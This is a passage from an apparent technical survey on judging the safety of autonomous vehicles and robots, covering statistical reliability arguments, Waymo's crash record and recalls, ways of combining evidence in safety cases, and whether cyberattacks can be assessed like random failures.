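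When *t* equals *T*, the probability is one half, so a machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has, on this evidence alone, an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For a 99 per cent chance of a year without failure, the assessor would need a record of 99 years without failure. The exact figure depends on the starting assumption used to represent knowing nothing, and another common choice gives 71 per cent instead of 50. Under either assumption, a failure-free record without other evidence supports confident predictions only over periods much shorter than the record itself.

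Assessors already know something about the system from its design and test results. Bayesian inference lets them state that knowledge as a *prior*, a set of probabilities that they then update with the operating record. However, a complete prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all of those. With conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues introduced in 2011, assessors state only the part of the prior that they can defend and assume the worst about the rest.

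For example, an assessor might be 90 per cent sure that a car's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human average, and have no further view about the rate. In the worst case, the car's rate is exactly a tenth of the average if the assessor is right and just above the average if not, since a slightly bad car is the hardest to tell from a good one. The odds that the car is no worse than human drivers then start at 9 to 1. Over *T* miles without a death, they grow by a factor of e^((*p* − *ε*)*T*), where *p* is the human rate and *ε* is a tenth of it. They reach 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who began at 50 per cent would need 300 million. The method therefore saves miles only if the assessor has good reason to be confident at the start.

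That reason has to come from the other fields. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) note that an earlier method for road-test data could combine prior knowledge with miles driven but did not explain where to get that knowledge. For a learned classifier, they derive it from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, and from tests of whether small changes to an input change the classifier's output.

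Troubitsyna and colleagues record a broader proposal, made at the 2024 seminar, to use the claims of a strong safety case as the prior and revise it with data from monitoring the fleet. The monitors could count only collisions and other failures of the whole vehicle, or they could also check individual claims with safety performance indicators like those in UL 4600. The seminar left open how to handle correlated measurements and how to combine confidence across a whole case.

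Seminar participants had also seen companies build up a record in stages, which they called bootstrapping. A company runs some miles with a safety driver on board, uses the clean record to forecast safe driving, then adds more miles without the driver and extends the forecast. In 2022 Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini showed mathematically that this can be sound under the right conditions. If an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the car's rate of fatal crashes is practically zero and assumes the worst otherwise, a clean record gives at least a 97 per cent chance that an equally long stretch will be clean too. Small steps keep the risk low while the record grows, because the chance is at least 99.6 per cent if the next stretch is only a tenth as long as the record.

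The calculation assumes that the software stays the same and that the company counts every crash. The seminar participants doubted both. After a crash, a manufacturer may argue that the event was too rare to count, was somebody else's fault or can't happen in the next version. The participants also disagreed about ethics. Some thought a company had to show that a driverless car works without a driver before selling it, while others wanted a safety driver on board while the company was still building confidence. In the discussion after his lecture *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman (2023) took the second, stricter view because other road users never agreed to take part in the test.

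### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest published record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its cars' crash rates with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, including drunk and tired ones, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both rates exclude freeways. The rates below are vehicles involved in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

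| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo plots its 95 per cent intervals on charts, and its figures allow a rough check of the first row. The figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The 95 per cent interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human figure is right, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent. Waymo also reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer with cyclists and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists.

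Waymo analysed its own record, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. According to Waymo, an earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* and found similar reductions for pedestrians and motorcyclists.

A more independent check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' accounts of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged that 22 per cent were crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Sixty-four of these involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against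 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where the cars had driven little. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage, which no federal rule requires companies to publish.

Both analyses find fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, but the size of the reduction depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues find 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busiest streets and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police reports for the whole urban area. Waymo's method may be fairer for cars that drive mostly downtown, but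 the 90 per cent reduction it reports for the city depends on that method. Teoh and colleagues' method gives a 76 per cent reduction in injury crashes there.

Empty cars complicate the comparison further. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an unreviewed preprint covering every operator, found that 28 per cent of the driverless crashes in its more severe group injured someone, against 66 per cent of comparable human crashes. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to doubt that empty seats explain most of the benefit.

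Jang also found a weakness in the crash reports, whose narratives the operators write. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model given only the narratives identified it as the striking vehicle in seven. Teoh and colleagues also used narratives to work out who had hit whom, though they did so by hand. They found that Waymo cars run into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often, but that figure is based on two such crashes, and a few misread narratives would change it considerably.

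None of this is enough to judge deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers in their data would have been involved in only about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet with the same rate would have no fatal crash about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, that rate implies about six. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a significant result, and it does not report deaths separately. With two fatal crashes on the record, the 95 per cent upper limit would be 6.3. This is above the human figure of about six, so nobody could say with 95 per cent confidence that the cars are involved in fatal crashes less often than human drivers.

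### School buses and construction zones

While this record was growing, Waymo recalled its software over behaviour that had not shown up in the crash figures. On 22 September 2025 one of its cars in Atlanta slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. American drivers have to wait because children may be crossing. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

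The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Five came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, is examining a further incident on 12 January and similar ones in the district. It lists Waymo and the school district as parties to the investigation.

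The second recall concerned freeways, where Waymo had carried passengers only since November 2025, according to the newsletter EVwire. In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving in that city. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo then took all its cars off freeways. The stated cause, quoted in the Washington Times (2026), was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo began installing a fix on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

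Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed the freeway problem. The school-bus problem arose on surface streets, but when a car passes a stopped bus without hitting a child, the comparison just records crash-free driving. The school district's records and Waymo's own monitoring of its fleet revealed the two problems.

### When past miles stop counting

The 3/*n* rule assumes *n* trials of the same system, but Waymo keeps changing its system. The school-bus recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 until a new release on 5 November, a span of 11 weeks. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week. At 3 million miles a week, it would drive 33 million miles in that time. If nobody died, the upper limit on the death rate would still be about 9 per 100 million miles, eight times the average that Kalra and Paddock used.

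Injuries are frequent enough that a release can be judged on them much sooner. At the rates in Waymo's table, there would be about 22 injury crashes in 33 million miles, compared with 124 for human drivers. If a release drove no better than people, the injury count would show it well before the 11 weeks were over.

Waymo defends pooling crash data across its software releases by arguing that safety researchers have long done the same with earlier technology, such as automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. The pooled record is better evidence of how well the company develops software than of how safe any one version is. Pooling is reasonable while the company's methods stay stable, but a single release can still introduce a new fault. Waymo itself uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a release is ready, rather than relying mainly on the record, and uses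 the crash figures afterwards to check whether those decisions were right.

In the same way, the record is weak evidence about new conditions. The cities in Waymo's comparison get no appreciable snow, so the 271 million miles driven there provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car encountered a stretch of flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, which led to another recall (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* gives the chronology). A company can learn from such an event and change where its cars go, but it cannot use miles on dry roads as evidence that its cars can handle floods.

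The operating record is weakest as evidence about attacks. A long period without one may mean that the defences are good, or only that no capable person has tried. Thousands of vehicles running the same software also can't be counted as independent trials, because someone who finds a way in could use it on all of them within hours.

### The dispute over average risk

Koopman accepts that an autonomous vehicle should do less harm overall than human drivers, but regards this as only the starting point. The average can improve while one group does worse. If human drivers in a region kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians, total deaths fall by half but pedestrian deaths rise by half. Waymo's own figures show no such shift, since pedestrian injuries have fallen more than most. The IIHS sample is too small to settle the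 question for cyclists, with only three crashes and an interval from 0.38 to 3.69 times the human rate.

In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman set out several conditions that a driverless vehicle should meet together:

- Its overall risk is acceptably low.
- It does not shift too much risk onto vulnerable people.
- It rarely drives in a way that would count as negligent in a human.
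- It rarely shows any specific dangerous behaviour of the kind that leads to a recall.
- It conforms reasonably well to the law and to social norms, including ethical and fair outcomes.

Only a developer who meets all of these conditions should then optimise something else, such as further safety or profit. A good score on one condition cannot make up for a failure on another. Society does not let a human driver run red lights as a reward for years without a crash, and Koopman sees no reason to treat a computer differently.

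Koopman also asks which human drivers the comparison should use. According to his 2023 slides, 28 per cent of fatal crashes involve alcohol and 26 per cent involve speeding, so a car that only matches the average driver is less safe than a sober, careful driver. A student's notes of the discussion record him suggesting that autonomous vehicles should aim to be 100 times safer than human drivers, with one factor of ten for uncertainty and another for harm that falls on different people. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that level of safety for deaths would take about 27.5 billion miles without a fatality. The target could guide design, but an operating record could not confirm it for many years.

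Those who favour net benefit reply that people die while regulators wait. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices. In a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive, he said people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". The association says in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expects these vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

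Waymo's figures give this argument some force, since they imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than with human drivers. If the fleet drives 3 million miles a week and human drivers took over all of its trips for four weeks, there would be about 37 extra injury crashes. That is a strong reason not to shut down a whole fleet over one fault, but a much weaker reason to refuse a narrow restriction. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating only during the hours when children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined. To defend that refusal by net benefit, the company would need to show that its cars prevented more harm in those hours than they risked around school buses, but it says the available mileage data do not allow adjustments for the time of day.

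American regulators already act on something close to Koopman's view, since a manufacturer has to recall vehicles that behave dangerously, whatever their overall crash rate. NHTSA's planned requirements for autonomous vehicles would go further by defining "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. In *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, Stillman reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to know with certainty whether its vehicle meets the requirements. Morrison has also called on companies to stop their cars obstructing emergency crews, who do not bring extra people to move the cars.

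## Whether different kinds of evidence can be added up

Long before the delivery vehicle has driven hundreds of millions of miles, someone has to decide whether it may use the road. That person might have a mathematical proof that the braking software meets its specification, the detector's score on held-out images, a security engineer's opinion that nobody will break in, and the results of an experiment in which operators answered messages on a screen. Each gives some reason to think the vehicle will stop for pedestrians, but the decision depends on how much confidence all four justify together.

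In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) describe a dependability case as reasoning that supports a claim at a particular level of confidence, which they argue should be expressed as a number. Doubt is the remaining probability, the chance that the claim is false even though the evidence for it seems sound.

Doubt is different from the probability of failure. If the braking software handles 4,602 emergency stops without failing, a calculation like the 3/*n* rule gives 99 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than one stop in 1,000. The one in 1,000 is a limit on how often the software fails, and the remaining 1 per cent is the assessor's doubt about whether that limit holds. That 1 per cent assumes that the test stops resembled real ones and that the testers noticed every failure, so any doubt about those assumptions is additional.

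Each of the four documents also depends on its own assumptions, and even the proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, sort evidence into seven families, including formal methods, expert opinion and field data. They call their scheme descriptive, so an assessor can't use it to work out how much expert opinion would make up for a missing test.

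### Why doubt outweighs a small failure probability

Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that the braking software fails on no more than one emergency stop in 10,000. For a wider safety calculation, the makers need the probability that it fails at the next stop. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) derived a cautious estimate of this probability in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

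Let *y* be the claimed limit on the failure probability and *x* the doubt about that claim. The expert has said nothing else, so the calculation assumes the worst in both cases:

- The claim is true with probability 1 − *x*. The worst failure probability is then *y* itself.
- The claim is false with probability *x*. The worst failure probability is then 1, which means that the software fails every time.

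The average is (1 − *x*)*y* + *x*, or *x* + *y* − *xy*. With *y* = 0.0001 and *x* = 0.01, this comes to about 0.0101, or one failure in 99 stops, and almost all of it comes from the doubt, *x*. If the makers improved the software tenfold, and the expert could claim one failure in 100,000 stops with the same confidence, the bound would fall only to 0.01001. Halving the doubt would nearly halve the bound.

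Bishop and colleagues had in mind the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, when experts could not agree that the software in its main protection system would fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and regulators accepted this figure. At one stage, some people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could treat one in 1,000 as certain. According to the bound, they would have needed 99.91 per cent confidence in the stronger claim. Nobody had clearly established how confident the assessors were, although later tests supported one in 1,000 with high confidence.

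Standards seldom require this information. Bishop and colleagues note that IEC 61508 attaches failure rates to its integrity levels but does not specify how confident anyone should be that a system achieves them. British practice already required risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". After Sizewell, members of an official study group suggested that assessors should also be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but regulators had not adopted this suggestion when the paper appeared.

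The bound falls sharply once the software has worked a few times, because one successful stop rules out software that always fails. If an expert is 99 per cent sure that the probability of failure is at most 0.0005, the bound starts at about 0.0105. After 50 representative stops without a failure, it drops to 0.00057, but it can never fall below 0.0005, because the expert has not said how likely any lower value is.

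An expert who has read a proof might believe there is a 50 per cent chance that the software contains no fault. Adding this belief lowers the bound to 0.00019 after 1,000 successful stops. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) studies this kind of belief for software simple enough that it might never fail in a given environment.

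A proof and a test record can therefore enter the same calculation, but only after an expert has turned the proof into a probability. That may be reasonable for a short braking program, but it would be much harder to defend for the pedestrian detector, which nobody expects to be perfect.

### Two arguments for the same claim

Engineers can also reduce doubt by supporting one claim with two separate arguments, or legs. A British defence standard recommended this in 1996 but did not explain how much confidence a second leg adds. Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood examined the question in 2003. In 2007, Littlewood and David Wright worked through an idealised example with one leg based on testing and the other on verification. In one plausible version, the second leg cut the doubt to a third of its original level. They also found cases in which adding a second leg that entirely supported the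 claim lowered overall confidence. Something similar could happen if the detector passed all of a million difficult images, because a reviewer might begin to suspect that the program marking the answers was faulty.

A second line of evidence is most useful when it would fail for different reasons from the first. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) describes an analysis of the code of YOLO, a widely used open-source vision system. The analysis found places where the code did not check that data was valid, so it might load incorrect but plausible weights (the numbers a network learns in training). A detector could therefore score very well in testing with the correct weights and later run with the wrong ones.

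For the delivery vehicle, the claim might be that the detector reports pedestrians at 25 metres or more. The machine-learning team supports it with scores on held-out images. The human-factors team asks volunteers to step out in front of the vehicle on a test track, in the ways people cross real streets. Suppose each leg of the argument has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound. If the legs fail independently, the chance that both are unsound is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

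Now suppose that both teams relied on the same survey of how people cross the town's streets. The machine-learning team used it to choose test images, and the human-factors team used it to write instructions for the volunteers. The survey covered one week in June and recorded nobody carrying a large object. One report refers to the "class distribution" and the other to the "crossing protocol", so a reviewer comparing their lists of assumptions may not notice that both reports depend on the same survey.

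If 5 points of each leg's 10 per cent doubt come from the survey, there is a 5 per cent chance that the survey makes both legs unsound. In the other 95 per cent of cases, each leg has a remaining doubt *r*, where 0.05 + 0.95*r* = 0.10, so *r* is about 0.053. The chance that both legs are unsound is then 0.05 + 0.95*r*², or about 5.3 per cent, which is more than five times the figure for independent legs. A third leg based on the same survey would barely help, because the chance that all three are unsound can't fall below 5 per cent.

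Combining evidence can also increase doubt. Two legs offer alternative support for one claim, but the vehicle's safety case has four branches that must all hold. If each branch carries 10 per cent doubt and the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one branch is false is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. It can be as high as 40 per cent if no two branches would ever be false together. If all the doubt came from a single assumption, the total would be only 10 per cent, so a common cause reduces the total doubt across branches, whereas it increases the doubt that remains with two legs. Anyone who combines the four documents therefore has to know which are alternatives and which are necessary.

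### Twelve methods put to the test

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve of the many methods researchers have proposed for calculating confidence in a whole argument. Five used Bayesian belief networks, in which an analyst draws the dependencies between claims and supplies probabilities for each. Six used the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence or related methods, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from a lack of information about it. The last used weighted averages.

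For each of the twelve methods, Graydon and Holloway recorded what its proposers claimed and what evidence they gave. Most proposers offered only an example with a plausible result, and just two methods had any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway then tried to reproduce each example and change it until the method gave an implausible answer. Where they could, they kept the proposers' own structures, weights and rules, so that nobody could blame a bad answer on misuse of the method.

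Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. This does not mean that the other three passed, because they had not reproduced an example for two of them. They concluded that all such methods need more validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. They were particularly worried that a precise calculation could lend authority to what they called, borrowing another writer's phrase, "superficially plausible nonsense".

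Averaging confidence in different kinds of evidence can give a misleading result. In one of the twelve methods, by Denney, Pai and Habli, an analyst can rate confidence in a computation as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets it. If the two have equal weight, and the analyst is certain of the proof but has no confidence in the specification, the average is 50 per cent. Yet a proof that software meets a worthless specification gives no reason to trust the computation.

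A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often. A method with known flaws might still do better on average than an experienced reviewer's unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept this possibility and say that a method's proposers would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show that it does. Reviewers' unaided judgement ought to be held to the same standard, since it may be no more reliable.

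Calculation is easier to justify when all the evidence concerns the same quantity. Dong and colleagues use their robustness tests to estimate the proportion of each small region of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, then weight the regions by the operational profile to get a single probability of error. This combines two kinds of machine-learning evidence without an arbitrary rule for converting one into the other. It isn't obvious how the method could include the operator experiment, because how long someone takes to read a message does not affect how often the detector mislabels an image.

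### Reasoning first, numbers later

To address these problems, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, postpones assigning numbers until each step of the safety case's reasoning is sound, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher claim must be true as well. This would prevent the mistake in the average above. If the proof supports the vehicle's safety only when the specification is correct, the case needs a separate claim that the specification is correct, and a strong proof cannot make up for a missing claim.

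The next step is to look for defeaters. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two types in their argument templates for Dstl. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a track test in which the detector missed someone at 20 metres. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true, such as the discovery that the test images came from a single week in June.

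Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest building a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. They invited outside experts from the United States and Germany to two workshops to look for defeaters in the templates. Outsiders who asked where each team got its crossing data might well discover that the teams shared a survey. A calculation would not reflect this unless someone had already entered it.

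Numbers come in only after the defeaters have been answered or accepted as remaining doubts. In slides from a 2024 panel, NCC Group (2024), the consultancy where Bloomfield works, describes a "conservative sum of doubts". Under this rule, four necessary branches with 10 per cent doubt each give a total doubt of 40 per cent, however the branches depend on one another. According to the slides, the numbers are for exploring trade-offs, while the verdict comes from an evaluator, who states whether they judge the system adequately safe.

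If halving the doubt about the detector would cost £1 million and halving the doubt about security would cost £100,000, adding up the doubts shows where the next £100,000 would do the most good, even if all the figures are rough. The total is a weaker basis for deciding whether to release the vehicle, because it leaves out every doubt that nobody identified.

The developers of Assurance 2.0 say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not defeat their approach to probabilities. That is an advantage over the earlier methods, but it does not amount to the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for. In their templates, Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and expect that in many cases people will simply work on the defeaters until they judge them insignificant. Two teams may disagree about when they have reached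 that point.

### A robot that hands over a table leg

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) compare different kinds of evidence about a real robot instead of adding them up. The robot, BERT 2, has a humanlike upper body and helps a person to assemble a table. It picks up a table leg and holds it out, and it should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently.

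They wanted to know how often the handover succeeds. A factory might require 95 per cent, while 60 per cent would do for a research prototype. They used three methods:

- **Formal verification.** They described the robot, the person and the sensors as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. A program called PRISM then calculated the chance of success over every possible path through this model.
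- **Simulation.** They ran the robot's actual control software with a virtual robot and a simplified virtual person.
- **Physical experiment.** Ten volunteers each took the table leg from the real robot ten times.

The formal model gave a success rate of almost 100 per cent, but the first 100 simulations gave only 80 per cent. The simulated robot sometimes dropped the leg, which the formal model did not allow for. Webster and colleagues then had the real robot grasp and carry the leg 100 times, and it dropped the leg three times. The formal model should have included drops, but the simulation had greatly overstated how often they happened. In the experiment with volunteers, 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded. The robot failed to register the person's pull in seven cases, lost track of the hand's location in three and dropped the leg in two.

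Webster and colleagues then corrected both models. In the simulation, they replaced placeholder values for the weight and materials of the objects, made the tracking system occasionally lose the leg, and allowed the virtual person to pull more gently. They adjusted the pulling force by trial and error until the failure rate was close to that in the real tests.

The formal model needed a more basic correction. It still gave almost 100 per cent with the sensor failure rates from the experiment, because the modelled robot could reread its sensors until they all gave the right answer, even though the failure rates applied to whole handovers rather than single readings. Allowing only one reading per sensor reduced the result to 90.0 per cent, and adding dropped legs reduced it to 88.2 per cent.

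| Method | First result | Main problem | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Almost 100% | No dropped legs; unlimited sensor readings | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% | Too many dropped legs; no realistic sensor failures | 87.8% |
| Physical experiment | 88% | Few volunteers, all trained and cooperative | Not repeated |

The three final results agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Webster and colleagues had fitted both models to the experiment, so the results are not independent. They report an average of 87.9 per cent, plus or minus 0.1. If the 100 handovers were independent trials, the experiment alone would give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 80 to 94 per cent. That interval is still narrow enough to conclude that the robot meets the 60 per cent requirement and misses the 95 per cent one, at least for people like the volunteers.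 Eight of the ten worked or studied in robotics, and each had practised until they succeeded three times in a row.

The disagreements were more informative than the final agreement because they led Webster and colleagues to the missing failure and the misused sensor rates. Averaging the first three results would have hidden both problems. The larger set of 500 simulations also revealed a crash in the control software that had not occurred in the experiment. The researchers could not rule out this crash on the real robot, so they added it to the formal model, which lowered the result to 88.0 per cent.

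The methods were less useful for checking each other's results on safety. One requirement was that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready. The formal model met it in every case, and the simulation met it in all 53 runs that tested it. But the simulation counted a person as ready whenever the sensors reported it, so it could not reveal a sensor mistake. The volunteers were always ready, so the physical experiment provided no evidence on this requirement. Another requirement was that the robot must start at restricted speed. The robot broke this rule in 20 of the 98 physical tests that gave a result and in 63 of the 500 simulations, but the formal model could not represent speed.

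The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes the study among its cases and lists extending it beyond narrow tasks as an open problem. Engineers can measure how often a robot drops a table leg by watching it 100 times, but to correct a model of the delivery vehicle's rare collisions in the same way, they would have to wait for many collisions.

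### What each view would accept

Supporters of separate assessments object to merged scores and do not need a single number. To persuade them, researchers would have to show that decisions based on a combined figure are at least as good as those based on separate reports. Their tests should include cases in which part of the evidence suddenly goes out of date, such as when someone publishes a way to attack the brakes.

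People who prefer a single hazard analysis would ask whether engineers have controlled each scenario that could lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas reject probabilities for software and human error, so they would be unlikely to accept either 40 or 4 per cent doubt as an answer. They would accept different kinds of evidence if each item showed that a particular constraint holds, and they would not need to add the items together. A method for calculating confidence might interest them if it reliably gave low scores to designs that later failed through interactions between working parts.

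For supporters of safety cases, the best available answer is an argument whose defeaters have all been convincingly rebutted, after capable outsiders have tried to find more. An experiment with planted flaws could test this too, if some reviewers used a confidence calculation and the flaws included a shared false assumption, such as the one involving the June survey.

Those who rely on the operating record would compare stated confidence with what happens in use. If assessors claim 90 per cent confidence in each of 200 statements about vehicles, about 20 should turn out to be false. If 60 do, the assessors' numbers are not worth adding up. This is the most direct test of the four, but it works only for moderate levels of confidence and for claims that can be checked against experience. At the 99.91 per cent that the Sizewell reasoning required, only about one claim in 1,100 should be false,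 so checking whether the assessors' confidence was justified would take several thousand comparable claims.

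## Whether attacks can be assessed like failures

Checking assessors' confidence against experience works only if future cases resemble past ones. Brake wear is usually predictable in this way, because pads wear at much the same rate from year to year, regardless of who is on the crossing. But an attacker chooses when to act, looks for the circumstances in which a failure would do the most harm, and repeats whatever works. The taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues describes attacks and breakdowns in the same terms, but engineers disagree about whether they can also assign attacks a rate and include them in the same calculation as breakdowns.

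### Two safeguards behind one gateway

Suppose the makers of the delivery vehicle add a second safeguard at crossings, an emergency brake that uses radar. It comes from another supplier and runs its own software. When someone steps out, the camera detector and the radar brake each fail in one case in 1,000 (these figures are invented). If they fail independently, both fail together in one case in a million.

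However, both receive software updates through the same wireless gateway, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can disable both. If *q* is the share of cases that occur while an attacker is in control, the chance of a double failure is *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.000001. If an attacker is in control for one day in ten years, *q* is about 1/3,650, which gives about 275 double failures per million cases instead of one.

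The calculation resembles the earlier one for contaminated brake fluid, where one cause also disabled two circuits. Engineers can estimate from service records how often fluid becomes contaminated, but they have no such records for *q*. *q* may stay at zero for years, then jump for the whole fleet once somebody finds a way to break in. The average also leaves out when failures happen. Random double failures would be scattered over many days and streets, but an attacker could choose to strike at the end of the school day.

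ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study that advised Britain's nuclear regulator, lists nine security issues that a safety justification should examine, including threats to the independence of safety barriers. It also warns that the "air gap" between safety equipment and outside networks often doesn't exist. The delivery vehicle's makers could update the radar brake by a separate route, but they would have to check that the two routes are really separate, which they would not be if one employee held the passwords for both.

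### The Jeep recall of 2015

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took over some controls of a Jeep Cherokee from several miles away while a journalist from *Wired* was driving it on a motorway. They gained access through the entertainment system's mobile connection and disabled the transmission. They also disabled the brakes at low speed in a car park. Within days Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, the first American car recall over a cybersecurity weakness.

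The company said it knew of no injuries and no attack apart from the demonstration. If each recalled vehicle covered 12,000 miles a year, the fleet drove about 17 billion miles a year. By the 3/*n* rule, one year without an attack would put the upper limit at about one attack per 5.6 billion miles. That figure could not show what would happen once somebody had a working method, although it would have looked reassuring. Fiat Chrysler later told NHTSA that it had first learned of the weakness in January 2014, about 18 months before the recall.

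The demonstration is also limited as evidence, because it proved that a remote attack on the car was possible but not that one was likely. Miller and Valasek are unusually skilled and had worked on the car for many months, and they could control the steering only at low speeds in reverse.

### What a failed attack shows

One successful attack refutes the claim that a system is secure, but no length of time without one can confirm it. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that nobody can therefore refute the claim that a particular measure is *necessary* for security, because that would require observing that a system is secure without it. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that does not disprove the advice to choose a longer one, since someone may still guess the short one tomorrow.

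The weaker claim that a measure *improves* security is almost as hard to refute. If people who use the measure fare no better than people who don't, its supporters can call it a second line of defence that helps only when the first fails. They can also say that the attack is too rare for the comparison to show a benefit. With one victim per million users a year, a useful comparison would need millions of users over several years.

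New attacks can therefore add measures to the list, but no evidence would justify removing one. The encryption patch alone used up 3 of the delivery vehicle's 10 spare metres of stopping distance. Three such measures would use 9 metres, and with a fourth the vehicle could no longer stop in time. The safety engineers would want to know which of the four to drop, and being told that all of them are necessary would not help them decide.

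Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, testers could send altered software updates to vehicles with and without a signature check and count how many each group installs, whereas nobody can test the bare claim that the check is necessary. Setting a time limit also helps. Nobody can refute the claim that someone will break in some day, or that a brake controller will fail some day. Reliability engineers avoid this problem by specifying a number of hours or trips.

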